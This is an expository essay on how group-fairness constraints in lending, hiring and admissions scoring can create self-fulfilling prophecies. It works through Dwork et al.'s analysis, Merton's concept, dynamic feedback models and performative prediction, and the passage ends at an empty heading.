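# Self-fulfilling prophecy in predictive scoring: how group-fairness constraints can entrench disadvantage

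## Scores, decisions and group-fairness constraints

Lenders, employers and colleges often judge people by a predictive score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to have a good outcome, such as repaying a loan or finishing a degree. People with high enough scores get the loan, job or place. When one social group scores lower on average than another, fewer of its members qualify. An institution may then adopt a group-fairness constraint, which requires some statistic of its decisions to be equal across groups. The statistic is most often the selection rate, the share of each group that receives the favourable decision.

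A group-fairness constraint can harm the disadvantaged group it is meant to help. If the people selected from that group go on to default or drop out, the group acquires a bad record, which becomes a reason to reject its members later. Computer scientists who study fairness call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. How this happens, and whether anyone could detect the risk in advance, depends on how scores turn into decisions and on what the constraint requires.

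### From score to decision

Institutions usually pick a cutoff and select everyone who scores above it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, studied a sample of 301,536 FICO scores from 2003. Lenders in the United States widely use these scores, which run from 300 to 850, and commonly require 620 for a loan at the prime rate. That cutoff corresponds to a non-default rate of 82%, where default means failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days, on at least one account, within the next 18 to 24 months. The chance of default on an individual new loan is much lower, about 2%, so how risky a score of 620 appears depends on which outcome is recorded.

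For a profit-seeking lender the right cutoff follows from what it gains and loses. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays, g the lender's gain on a repaid loan and l its loss on a default. The expected profit from lending is

p × g − (1 − p) × l,

which is positive when p exceeds l / (g + l). That ratio is the break-even point. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, build their model of lending on this expression, and Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, derive the break-even point from a general table of costs for right and wrong decisions. A default usually costs a lender more than a repaid loan earns, so the point lies above one half. A lender that breaks even at 82% loses about 4.6 times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment.

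The break-even probability of repayment is the same for every group, but the score cutoff may differ because people with the same score may repay at different rates in different groups. In the FICO study, the profit-maximising lender sets each racial group's cutoff at the score where 82% of the group's members with that score do not default. A single cutoff for everyone still earns 99.3% of the maximum profit.

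### Why no one observes the true score

The p in that formula is a person's true score, the actual probability of the good outcome, which a lender can only estimate. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write r(x) for the true risk among people with recorded attributes x, and s(x) for the score, which may be only loosely related to r(x). Even r(x) is a rate among everyone with the same recorded attributes, and those people can differ in ways that matter for repayment.

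The difficulty is older than machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, find it in the work of Robert Guion. In 1966, Guion defined unfair discrimination in employment as unequal chances of being hired for people with equal probabilities of success on the job. He recognized that an employer can observe success and failure after hiring, but not the probability of either.

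One person's outcome is very weak evidence of their true score. If eighty of a hundred borrowers repay, each of the hundred may have had a true score of 0.8, or eighty may have been certain to repay and twenty certain to default. The repayment record is the same in both cases. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) makes the general point that nobody can determine from outcomes alone even whether the underlying probabilities are fractions or all zeros and ones.

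A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and it can affect most of a lender's applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses a 2012 cohort of 390,644 applications to the American online lender LendingClub, which funded 53,367 and rejected the other 337,277, about 86%. Of the funded loans, 8,644 defaulted. The missing outcomes distort both the training and the testing of credit models. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers who evaluate these models only on approved applicants systematically misstate their accuracy and fairness for the full pool of applicants.

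### What the constraints require

An unconstrained score comes from a model trained for accuracy alone, and a constrained score comes from a model trained or adjusted to satisfy a group-fairness constraint. Many papers call the unconstrained model "unfair" and the constrained one "fair", which presupposes an answer to the question in dispute. In the formulas below, A is a person's group (a or b), R is the score, D = 1 means that the institution selects the person, and Y = 1 means that the person has the good outcome, or would have it if selected.

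**Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).

Demographic parity requires a lender that approves 30 of 100 applicants from one group to approve 60 of 200 from the other. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace a version of the idea to a 1971 paper by Richard Darlington, who introduced it as a "starkly simple" criterion. Auditors can check it by counting decisions, without knowing who repaid. In practice they tolerate some gap. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) says the standard procedure is to compute the statistic on a test set and compare it with a fixed limit such as the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Ferrara warns that for small groups an apparent violation may be mostly noise.

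Parity at one cutoff does not guarantee parity at another. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four people, two in each group. Group a has scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and group b has scores of 0.45 and 0.65. With a cutoff of 0.5, the lender selects one person from each group. With a cutoff of 0.6, the lender selects nobody from group a and one of the two people in group b, so the selection rates differ by 0.5 (the paper mistakenly gives 0.67).

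**Mean-score parity** is a looser condition, and it concerns the scores themselves:

E[R | A = a] = E[R | A = b],

where E stands for the average. Developers like it because an average moves smoothly as they adjust a model, while a count of selected people jumps. It can also hold exactly when the decisions are very unequal. In another example from Han and colleagues, five members of group a score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and six members of group b all score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5. A lender with a cutoff of 0.45 would select everyone in group b and one in five of group a; at 0.6 it would still select one in five of group a, and nobody from group b. To get equal selection rates at every cutoff, a developer has to match the whole distribution of scores.

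**Equal opportunity** requires equal selection rates among the people who would have the good outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group a would repay, and 40 of 100 in group b. Under equal opportunity, a lender that approves 60 of those 80 must approve 30 of those 40, or 75% in each group. The overall selection rates can still differ. Hardt and colleagues gave the criterion its present name, though Nancy Cole had published an equivalent in the educational testing literature in 1973. Liu and colleagues use true scores instead of outcomes, calculating a group's rate as the sum of its selected members' true scores divided by the sum for all its members.

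Either form of the constraint requires a lender to know which applicants would have repaid, and it does not know this for the applicants it rejected. Measuring the gap on accepted applicants alone does not help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap is then always zero, because the selection rate among accepted applicants is 100% in both groups.

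When groups repay at different rates, fairness constraints reduce the lender's profit, some much more than others. In the FICO study, with break-even at an 82% repayment rate, a lender keeps 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity and 69.8% under demographic parity. The losses may also extend beyond the institution. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, the later version of the 2018 paper, that a college following popular formal definitions of fairness could admit a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than if it had pursued those goals directly.

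### Where a developer imposes the constraint

A developer can act on the data before training (pre-processing), on the model during training (in-processing), or on the finished scores (post-processing). *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing methods into these three groups.

One approach changes the training data to weaken the link between group membership and the outcome or the other attributes. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) lists the common techniques: giving some records more weight, resampling records, or recoding applicants' data in a way that makes their group hard to recover but keeps most of the predictive information. The developer then trains an ordinary model on the modified data.

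During training, the developer typically adds a penalty to the quantity that the model minimises:

prediction error + λ × (gap between groups).

The gap may be the difference in selection rates or, often, in mean scores. The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. The penalty can alter the weight the model puts on any attribute, so it can change both the group's average and the within-group order, which is the ranking of a group's own members.

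Adjusting finished scores can be much simpler. Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and choose a separate cutoff for each group, which requires only the joint distribution of score, group and outcome. With one fixed cutoff per group, the order within each group stays the same, and the lender goes further down one group's list or stops earlier on another's. Some stricter constraints also require a lottery among people whose scores fall between two cutoffs. Liu and colleagues note that cutoffs that depend on group membership may be challenged in court.

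Intervention in training is common. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), a study of projects on GitHub, found intervention in training in 44.8% of projects and intervention in the data in 37.9%. Projects for credit approval used all three approaches. The popularity of training-time methods matters for who gets selected, because these methods can reorder people within a group without anyone having decided to do so.

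### Who gets selected, and what happens to them

Demographic parity fixes how many members of a group the lender selects, but not which ones. A lender that must approve 30 of 100 applicants can choose the 30 most likely to repay, the 30 least likely to repay, or 30 at random, and the selection rate is 30% in each case. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) objected to demographic parity, which they call statistical parity, on this ground. One of their examples is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an institution chooses unqualified members of a group. Equal opportunity narrows the choice because only applicants who would repay count towards the rate, but it does not limit how many applicants who would default the lender also approves.

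*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines a decision rule as within-group fair if every selected member of a group has a higher probability of the good outcome than every rejected member of the same group. Demographic parity is compatible with this condition but does not imply it, and some other group constraints can conflict with it. For example, if selected people must succeed at the same rate in every group, an institution may do best for itself by passing over stronger members of a group for weaker ones. Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-group fairness*, raised the corresponding worry that a trained model can be fair between groups and still treat people in the same group unfairly.

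A lender can select a group's members in the right order and still harm some of them by selecting too many. To reach the required selection rate, it may go so far down a list ranked exactly by true score that many borrowers default and their credit scores fall. Conversely, if a group has many strong applicants, its average results can be good even when the lender chooses poorly among them.

### Ten applicants and a lender

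Suppose ten people from a disadvantaged group apply for a loan, and their true repayment probabilities are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose also that the lender knows these probabilities, though no real lender could. The lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8. It expects to gain 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 by lending to the applicant at 0.85 and to lose 0.25 by lending to the applicant at 0.75. With no fairness constraint, it lends to the top two applicants and rejects the other eight.

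## The original argument: equal selection rates can hide a bad choice of people

Now suppose the lender must approve four of these ten applicants, because it approves 40% of applicants from another group. The table shows the expected results of three of the many ways to choose the four, with profit in the same units as before.

| Who gets the four loans | Expected repayments | Repayment rate | Lender's expected profit |
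|---|---|---|---|
| The four strongest applicants | 3.2 | 80% | 0 |
| Four applicants drawn at random | 2.0 | 50% | −6 |
| The four weakest applicants | 0.8 | 20% | −12 |

The selection rate is 40% in every row, so an auditor who counted approvals could not tell the rows apart. With only four loans, the number of defaults depends heavily on chance. Even among the four strongest applicants, two or more would default about 17% of the time. Over many rounds of lending, the average number of defaults for each row would become clear.

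Suppose the lender then takes the repayment rate of the group's past borrowers as the chance that any new applicant from the group will repay. If that rate is 80%, the lender expects to break even on each loan to the group. At 50% it expects to lose 1.5 per loan, and at 20% it expects to lose 3, so in both cases it would prefer to reject everyone in the group. If the next ten applicants were just like the first ten, it would turn away the two at 0.95 and 0.85, whom it would have approved if there had never been a quota.

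The record looks even worse when compared with the other group's. Suppose that group's ten applicants have the same ten probabilities, and the lender picks the best four. The lender then records an 80% repayment rate for that group and 50% or 20% for the first, and the whole gap comes from its own choices.

### How a lender comes to choose badly

Dwork and colleagues described this danger in a paper posted as a preprint in November 2011 and published in conference proceedings in 2012. They use "vendor" for whoever classifies people, such as a bank or an advertiser. In their main example, the vendor deliberately picks unqualified members of a protected group so that it can later argue that spending resources on the group is pointless. They call this senseless, and in an appendix they describe the vendor as willing to cut off its nose to spite its face.

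The appendix adds a less malicious vendor, who selects members of the group at random instead of looking for qualified ones and so accidentally gives the group a bad record. The harm comes from selecting carefully in one group and at random in the other. A lender that chose at random in both groups would get comparable records for both.

Dwork and colleagues also describe a variant involving job interviews, which they credit to a private communication from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates. The firms meet this quota but put less effort into finding minority candidates who could compete for the job. Because the quota doesn't cover hiring, such a firm would interview many minority candidates and hire few. Dwork and colleagues say only that this "apparently occurs", so it is an anecdote.

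A decision-maker can also choose the wrong people out of ignorance. In another of their examples, the most talented students in a minority culture go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An organisation that wants talent but knows only the majority culture recruits people with a background in economics. It may hire from both groups at the same rate and still select the less talented members of the minority. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, which many people would regard as fair.

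A training algorithm can produce the same result without anyone intending it. Hardt and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a model can satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, and that this can arise naturally when the training data contain few or no members of the other group. A model learns from past outcomes which attributes go with repayment. With thousands of records from the majority and a few dozen from a minority, it may rank the majority well and the minority hardly better than at random. A penalty for unequal selection rates then makes the model select more of the minority without improving how it ranks them. Training for accuracy does little to correct this, because if a group makes up 2% of the training records, getting every one of its members wrong adds only two percentage points to the model's overall error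 rate.

Kim and colleagues give an example of two models that receive the same parity penalty. Each person has one attribute, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. The first model selects everyone above one half. The second selects people above one half in one group and below one half in the other. Both models select half of each group, so the penalty is zero for both. If the attribute measured ability to repay, the second model would lend to the half of one group most able to repay and the half of the other least able to.

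### Whether the argument holds

Put as a chain, the argument runs as follows.

1. A rule of equal selection rates leaves open which members of a group the decision-maker selects.
2. Some decision-makers will choose weaker members than they could have chosen.
3. The people they choose will do badly.
4. The decision-maker, or somebody else, will take this record as evidence about the whole group.
5. On that evidence, decision-makers will reject later members who would have done well.

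The rule by definition does not specify who gets selected, but whether anyone exploits this is an empirical question. Deliberate sabotage looks expensive. In the example, a lender under the quota expects to break even by lending to the four strongest applicants and to lose 12 by lending to the four weakest. Escaping the quota would earn it 1 per round, the profit on its two best applicants, so it would need twelve rounds without the quota to recover the cost of one round of sabotage. Carelessness seems more plausible, because finding strong applicants takes money and effort, and a firm that only wants to pass an audit has little reason to spend either. A wasted interview also costs far less than a default, which may make the interview variant the most realistic of the cases.

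Weaker borrowers default more often than stronger ones, but most of them may still repay. If all ten applicants had repayment probabilities above 0.8, the lender would make money even on the worst four, and choosing carelessly would not create a bad record that could be held against anyone.

Dwork and colleagues assert, without testing it, that a lender will judge the whole group by the few it selected. This is the part of the argument most open to doubt, because a lender that knows how it chose has no reason to make that inference. If it picked the four weakest applicants and 20% of them repaid, it should have expected that result, and it has learned nothing about the other six. If it picked at random and 50% repaid, it has learned something true, since 50% is the average for all ten. It goes wrong only if it applies that average to each applicant, or compares it with the 80% of a group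 from which it chose carefully. The danger comes from a lender that chose more or less at random but believes it chose well. It will read 50% as the best the group can do and expect the remaining six applicants to be worse, although on average they are just as good.

The lender's conclusion also depends on what it records. Suppose income separates the strong applicants from the weak ones. A lender that studies its defaults by income will find that low-income borrowers defaulted, and it can keep lending to high-income members of the group. If it never recorded income, or has too few borrowers to distinguish the effect of income from that of group membership, it is likely to blame the group. A rival bank or a legislator who has only the totals for each group cannot know how the lender chose its borrowers.

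While the quota stands, the lender must keep approving 40% of the group whatever it believes. It can take the final step of excluding people only after somebody repeals the quota, or in decisions that the quota does not cover, such as the size of a loan. Other lenders without a quota could act on the bad record at once. The record is therefore useful mainly as an argument against the quota, which fits the motive that Dwork and colleagues give their malicious vendor.

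### Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy

The term is much older than the fairness literature. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined it as a false belief that leads to new behaviour which makes the belief come true. His first example is an imaginary solvent bank in 1932 that fails because a rumour spreads that it is insolvent and depositors rush to withdraw their money.

Merton's main subject was race relations in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of unemployed Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, took work from employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists then cited the strikebreaking as their reason for the exclusion. Merton argued that the exclusion had come first. His evidence was that Black strikebreakers virtually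 disappeared from industries where the unions began to admit Black members. He gives no figures, and other things may have changed in those industries. Still, the case supports the doubtful step in the lending argument, because the unionists judged all Black workers by the conduct of some and did not notice that they had helped produce that conduct.

Merton also reports a case in which experience corrected a false expectation. In a Pittsburgh housing project that was half Black and half white, only one in twenty-five white residents had expected race relations to run smoothly, and one in five had expected serious trouble. Three-quarters of the most apprehensive later said the races got along fairly well. These residents had gone on living beside the people they had worried about. A lender that stops lending to a group gets no such correction, because it never learns which of the rejected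 applicants would have repaid.

The fairness argument differs from Merton's concept, although both are called self-fulfilling prophecy. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions for the term. A belief must cause behaviour that makes the belief true, and at least some of the people involved must mistake the order of events, thinking that the belief only reflected how things already were. Biggs excludes cases in which the believer wrongly thinks that the belief has come true.

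The vendor who deliberately picks the four weakest applicants does not fit these conditions well. It knows what it is doing, so only its audience can be misled. Its loans also haven't yet made the belief true, because the other six applicants are as likely to repay as before. The vendor has changed only the group's record, which is now misleading evidence about the group. The careless vendor fits no better at first, because it can choose badly without any belief about the group, and the belief comes later, from the record. In either case, the prophecy would fulfil itself in Merton's sense only if the defaults or later rejections made members of the group less able to repay, for instance by damaging their credit or discouraging them from training for a career.

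### Reverse tokenism and subset targeting

Dwork and colleagues list two other abuses that are easy to confuse with this one. In reverse tokenism, a bank answers a rejected applicant who says it denied them a loan because they belong to a protected group. The bank points to an obviously better-qualified person from outside the group whom it also rejected. Rejecting that one good customer lets it deflect every such complaint. The bank makes its bad choice within the better-off group, so the choice does not give the protected group a bad record. Instead, the bank uses it to defend discrimination that is already going on.

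Subset targeting is possible because parity for a whole group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. For example, an advertiser could show an ad to equal shares of two groups, but pick members of the protected group who are likely to want the product and members of the other group who are very unlikely to want it. Nearly everyone who clicks then belongs to the protected group. The advertiser has chosen well in the protected group and badly in the other, the reverse of the lending example.

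A model can also treat subsets unevenly even when nobody intends it. Kim and colleagues trained models on a German credit dataset, holding the gap in average scores between men and women at 0.045. Among younger people, the selection rates of men and women differed by about 12 percentage points under three standard methods and by about 8 under the method Kim and colleagues propose. The test set had only 200 people and the standard errors were 3 to 5 points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

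### Similar people, similar chances

The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose is to require that similar people receive similar treatment. They start from a measure of distance d(x, y), which is near 0 if two people x and y are alike for the purpose at hand and near 1 if they are very different. The decision-maker gives each person a probability of each outcome. When the only outcomes are approval and rejection, the requirement is

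|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It means that the treatment of two people may not differ by more than the people themselves do. Within that limit, the decision-maker may pursue its own interests, and it can find the rule that serves them best by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

Suppose the distance between any two of the ten applicants is the difference in their repayment probabilities. The condition then rules out lending to exactly the four weakest, because the applicant at 0.35 would be certain to get a loan and the one at 0.45 would have no chance, although they differ by only 0.1. It rules out lending to exactly the four strongest for the same reason. Any sharp cutoff between close neighbours breaks the condition, so the lender has to hold a weighted lottery instead. The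 most profitable lottery that fills four places on average gives the weakest applicant no chance and each of the others a chance about 0.106 below their repayment probability, so the strongest has an 84% chance of a loan. The expected repayment rate is 70%, compared with 80% for the four strongest.

The condition also permits choices that it might seem designed to stop. A lottery that gives everybody a 40% chance satisfies it by treating all applicants identically, so the careless vendor passes. A hostile vendor could reverse the weighted lottery to favour weak applicants, for a repayment rate of 30%. The condition stops the vendor from doing this in the disadvantaged group alone, because it applies across groups as well as within them. If the vendor gives strong applicants in the other group a good chance of a loan, it must give equally strong applicants in the disadvantaged group nearly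 the same chance. It could still choose badly, but only by doing so in both groups.

### Fair affirmative action

Treating similar people similarly produces equal selection rates only when the groups are themselves similar. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with an example about loan advertisements. A minority is 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of the majority. An advertiser is allowed to treat people with low scores differently from people with high scores. If it shows everyone with a low score a message designed to drive customers away, it loses 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, even though it has treated similar people alike. Requiring equal selection rates on top of the full condition that similar people be treated similarly would leave the advertiser little choice except to treat everybody the same, whatever their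 credit.

Their compromise, which they call fair affirmative action, requires parity between the groups and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes it between them. It first matches each member of the disadvantaged group to a weighted mixture of people in the other group, so that the matches together cover the other group evenly. Among the matchings that do this and give similar members of the disadvantaged group similar mixtures, it picks one with the smallest average distance between people and their matches. It then finds the best rule for the other group, counting the decision-maker's losses on both groups, and gives each member of the disadvantaged group the average treatment of their matches.

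The matching protects against the self-fulfilling prophecy. If a regulator imposed parity but dropped the condition between groups, the vendor could run the upside-down lottery in the disadvantaged group alone. Keeping the distances small discourages this because it tends to pair strong applicants in one group with strong applicants in the other. The protection weakens as the groups move apart. If distance is the difference between two scores, and every member of one group scores above every member of the other, then all possible matchings have the same average distance, so keeping the distances small no longer favors the sensible matching.

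### Who decides which people are similar

All of this requires a distance measure, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying the assumption that one is available one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ideally the measure would reflect the truth about people or, failing that, society's best current approximation. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They point out that lenders and colleges already use such measures in the form of credit scores and admissions formulas. They think machine learning could help to compare people within one group, but comparing people from different groups may take human judgement and knowledge of the field.

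No single measure of similarity suits every decision. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021) note in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* that two people may be similar as candidates for college but dissimilar as candidates for a loan. Hardt and colleagues cited the difficulty of finding a suitable measure as a reason to base their own criterion on actual outcomes, and Kim and colleagues say that depending on such a measure makes the whole approach harder to use in practice.

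Similarity is also hard to measure in lending. The natural measure is the difference in true scores, which nobody observes, so a regulator would probably use credit scores instead. But a person's credit score drops after a default. If a lender has already made bad loans to members of a group, those borrowers will look less similar to good applicants than they did before, and the regulator will treat the effects of the lender's earlier choices as facts about the borrowers.

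## Why an accurate score does not prevent harm

In the cases so far, a group got a bad record because someone chose its weaker members or chose at random. A lender that makes no mistakes can also leave a group worse off. If a loan, job or college place makes people better qualified, a group that starts behind and receives fewer of them will fall further behind, even if every decision was correct when it was made.

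### How the gap widens

The argument has four premises. The score is accurate today. The institution selects the people with the highest scores. Being selected improves a person's later qualifications. And one group, a, starts out less qualified on average than another group, b. Let s stand for a group's selection rate and g for the average gain to a selected person. After one round of decisions,

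new gap = old gap + g × (s_b − s_a).

Accurate selection normally picks a larger share of the better-qualified group, so the gap between the groups grows whenever g, the average gain from being selected, is positive. When the lender was free to choose, it approved two of the ten applicants in the first group (20%) and 40% of the other group. If a loan raises a borrower's repayment probability by 0.05 on average, the first group's average rises by 0.01 and the other group's by 0.02. The next round starts with a wider gap, which tends to push the selection rates further apart.

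Every prediction in this process is correct, so a more accurate model would not stop it. By contrast, a lender that chose applicants at random would select both groups at the same rate and leave the gap between them unchanged.

Accuracy can also work in a disadvantaged group's favour. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of pre-trial release in New York, where an algorithm was better at telling low-risk from high-risk defendants. In principle, the city could have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. African-Americans and Hispanics, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would have gained most. But when an institution has a fixed number of jobs or places, a better score changes only who gets them.

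### A model in which nobody makes a mistake

*Dynamic fairness* (Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues, 2019) presents a small mathematical model of the fixed-places case. In each round, an institution has n places. Each person's qualification is drawn from an exponential distribution (many low values and a few high ones) with their group's mean. By definition, the n most qualified people are the ones who will succeed. The institution can see everyone's qualification and selects exactly those people.

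If a group has mean μ and the cutoff is c, the institution selects a share P = exp(−c/μ) of the group. The group's mean then changes as follows:

next μ = (1 − α) × μ + β × P.

Here α is the fraction of their qualification that people lose each round, for example because they spend savings on living expenses, and β is the gain from being selected. The same cutoff applies to both groups, and it changes each round so that the institution fills exactly n places.

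Paaßen and colleagues illustrate the model with 100 people in a disadvantaged group, 200 others, 50 places, α = 0.5 and β = 5. The table uses those settings, with starting means of 1.5 and 2.0. The numbers of people selected are expected values, so they need not be whole.

| Round | Mean, disadvantaged group | Mean, other group | Selected from the 100 | Selected from the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
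| 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 11.2 | 38.8 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.97 | 9.2 | 40.8 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.01 | 6.4 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 2.09 | 3.2 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.22 | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 2.34 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

In round 1, 11.2% of the disadvantaged group and 19.4% of the others exceed the cutoff of 3.28. The disadvantaged group's next mean is 0.5 × 1.5 + 5 × 0.112 = 1.31. The gap grows in any round where β times the difference in selection rates exceeds α times the current gap, as it does in round 1 (0.41 versus 0.25). By round 6 the institution selects almost nobody from the disadvantaged group, whose mean is approaching zero while the other group's approaches 2.5.

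The institution satisfies equal opportunity in every round, because it selects everyone who would succeed in either group. It also selects no one who would fail, so it meets the stricter criterion of equalized odds, which requires equal selection rates among those people too. It applies one cutoff to everybody and does not use group membership. Of the criteria that Paaßen and colleagues consider, it violates only demographic parity. By round 6, the institution can satisfy equal opportunity while selecting almost no one from the disadvantaged group, since hardly anyone in that group would succeed.

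Under demographic parity, the institution instead selects one person in six from each group, and the gap halves every round, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. Both means settle at 1.67. Once the groups are equal, the best people in each group are also the best people overall, so parity no longer reduces accuracy. Demographic parity is the only constraint that prevents exclusion here, although it left room for sabotage in the previous section.

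Parity helps the worse-off group but leaves the better-off group at 1.67 instead of 2.5. The long-run average over all 300 people is 1.67 either way, because the institution distributes fifty equal gains per round regardless of who receives them.

Several assumptions make the decline so steep. People who are not selected lose half their qualification each round and can regain it only by being selected later. If schooling or a second employer also helped them, the group's mean would settle somewhere above zero. Places must also be scarce. With the exponential distribution, a small gap grows only if the institution selects fewer than about 37% of all applicants. In the model, success is also a contest for a fixed number of places, which suits jobs better than loans, since one borrower's repayment does not stop another from repaying. The model leaves out people's decisions about acquiring skills,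 which are central to some economic models of discrimination. Paaßen and colleagues offer it as proof that perfect classifiers can produce lasting inequality in some settings, and do not claim that it is realistic.

### When selection does harm

The most questionable assumption is that everyone gains from being selected, including people who then fail. In round 1, demographic parity requires the institution to select 16.7 people from the disadvantaged group, although only 11.2 of them are among the fifty who would succeed. The model assigns the other 5.4 the same gain of 5 as those who succeed. That might be reasonable for a job in which people learn something even if they do badly, but it is hard to believe for a loan that ends in default.

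Suppose instead that a person who is selected and fails loses 5. After one round, the disadvantaged group's mean is 1.04 under parity and 1.31 under accurate selection. The other group's mean is 1.83 under parity and 1.97 under accurate selection. Parity leaves both groups worse off than accurate selection does, and the gap between them is wider, at 0.79 compared with 0.66. Parity would leave a smaller gap than accurate selection after this round only if the loss from a failure were less than 2.5, half the gain from a success.

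The conclusion reverses if selection harms people on average. Suppose a lender's loans are so expensive that the average borrower's repayment probability falls by 0.05. The average repayment probability then falls by 0.02 in the group with a 40% approval rate and by 0.01 in the disadvantaged group, which has a 20% approval rate. The gap shrinks because a smaller share of the disadvantaged group received the harmful loans. Raising that group's approval rate to 40% would lower its average by another 0.01.

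An accurate score does not rule out harm, because the score predicts repayment and a borrower can repay a loan that did them no good. Someone who empties their savings to meet the payments counts as a success in the lender's records. The direction of the argument therefore depends on the sign of g, which nobody can infer from a model's accuracy. Finding it requires estimating what would have happened to the same people without the loan.

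### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general treatment of performative predictions. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

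Developers usually judge a model by its error on a fixed body of data. When predictions are performative, the data depend on which model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues therefore define two senses in which a model can be the best. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

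They show the difference with a biased coin, which translates easily into lending. Suppose there are equal numbers of strong and weak borrowers, and the model predicts repayment probabilities of 0.5 + t for the strong and 0.5 − t for the weak. The actual probabilities are

0.5 + (m + εt) and 0.5 − (m + εt),

where m is the difference that exists anyway and ε is the strength of the model's influence. If the developer minimises squared error, the stable model has t = m / (1 − ε) and the optimal model has t = m / (1 − 2ε).

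If m = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a developer who starts by predicting repayment rates of 70% and 30% for the two kinds of borrower will find that 74% and 26% repay. Retraining on those results moves the actual rates to 74.8% and 25.2%, and further retraining settles at 75% and 25%. The predictions now match the outcomes, and the squared error is 0.1875. The performatively optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, while the actual rates are about 77% and 23%. Its predictions are too extreme, but its squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because it pushes the two repayment rates further apart, which makes borrowers' behaviour easier to predict.

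Both models harm the weak borrowers, who would repay 30% of the time if a model did not distinguish between borrowers, but 25% under the stable model and 23% under the optimal one. "Optimal" here means only that the model minimizes prediction error. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a developer can choose an objective that rewards good outcomes instead of correct forecasts.

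Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If those conditions fail, retraining may never converge.

In the later paper, Perdomo proves that a developer can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even within many subgroups and however the predictions influence people. But these predictions can also have the largest error of any available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) had already found cases in which methods for finding stable models select the worst one.

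Suppose the depositors of Merton's solvent bank act on a published forecast. If the forecast puts the chance of failure above 50%, they all withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it is below 50%, they stay and the bank survives. At exactly 50%, the two results are equally likely. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated, meaning that the event happens as often as predicted, but it is uninformative. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would both be exactly right, but the 100% forecast would cause the bank to fail. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to choose 0% over 100%.

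Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* that when predictions change people's behaviour, stable models can polarise a population and make much larger errors for one group than another. They also find that common fairness methods may fail in this setting and keep the model from becoming stable. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* that a policymaker who can influence behaviour can use that power to reduce inequities over time, and may then be able to satisfy fairness definitions that conflict when predictions don't change behaviour.

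### Accurate predictions and worse treatment

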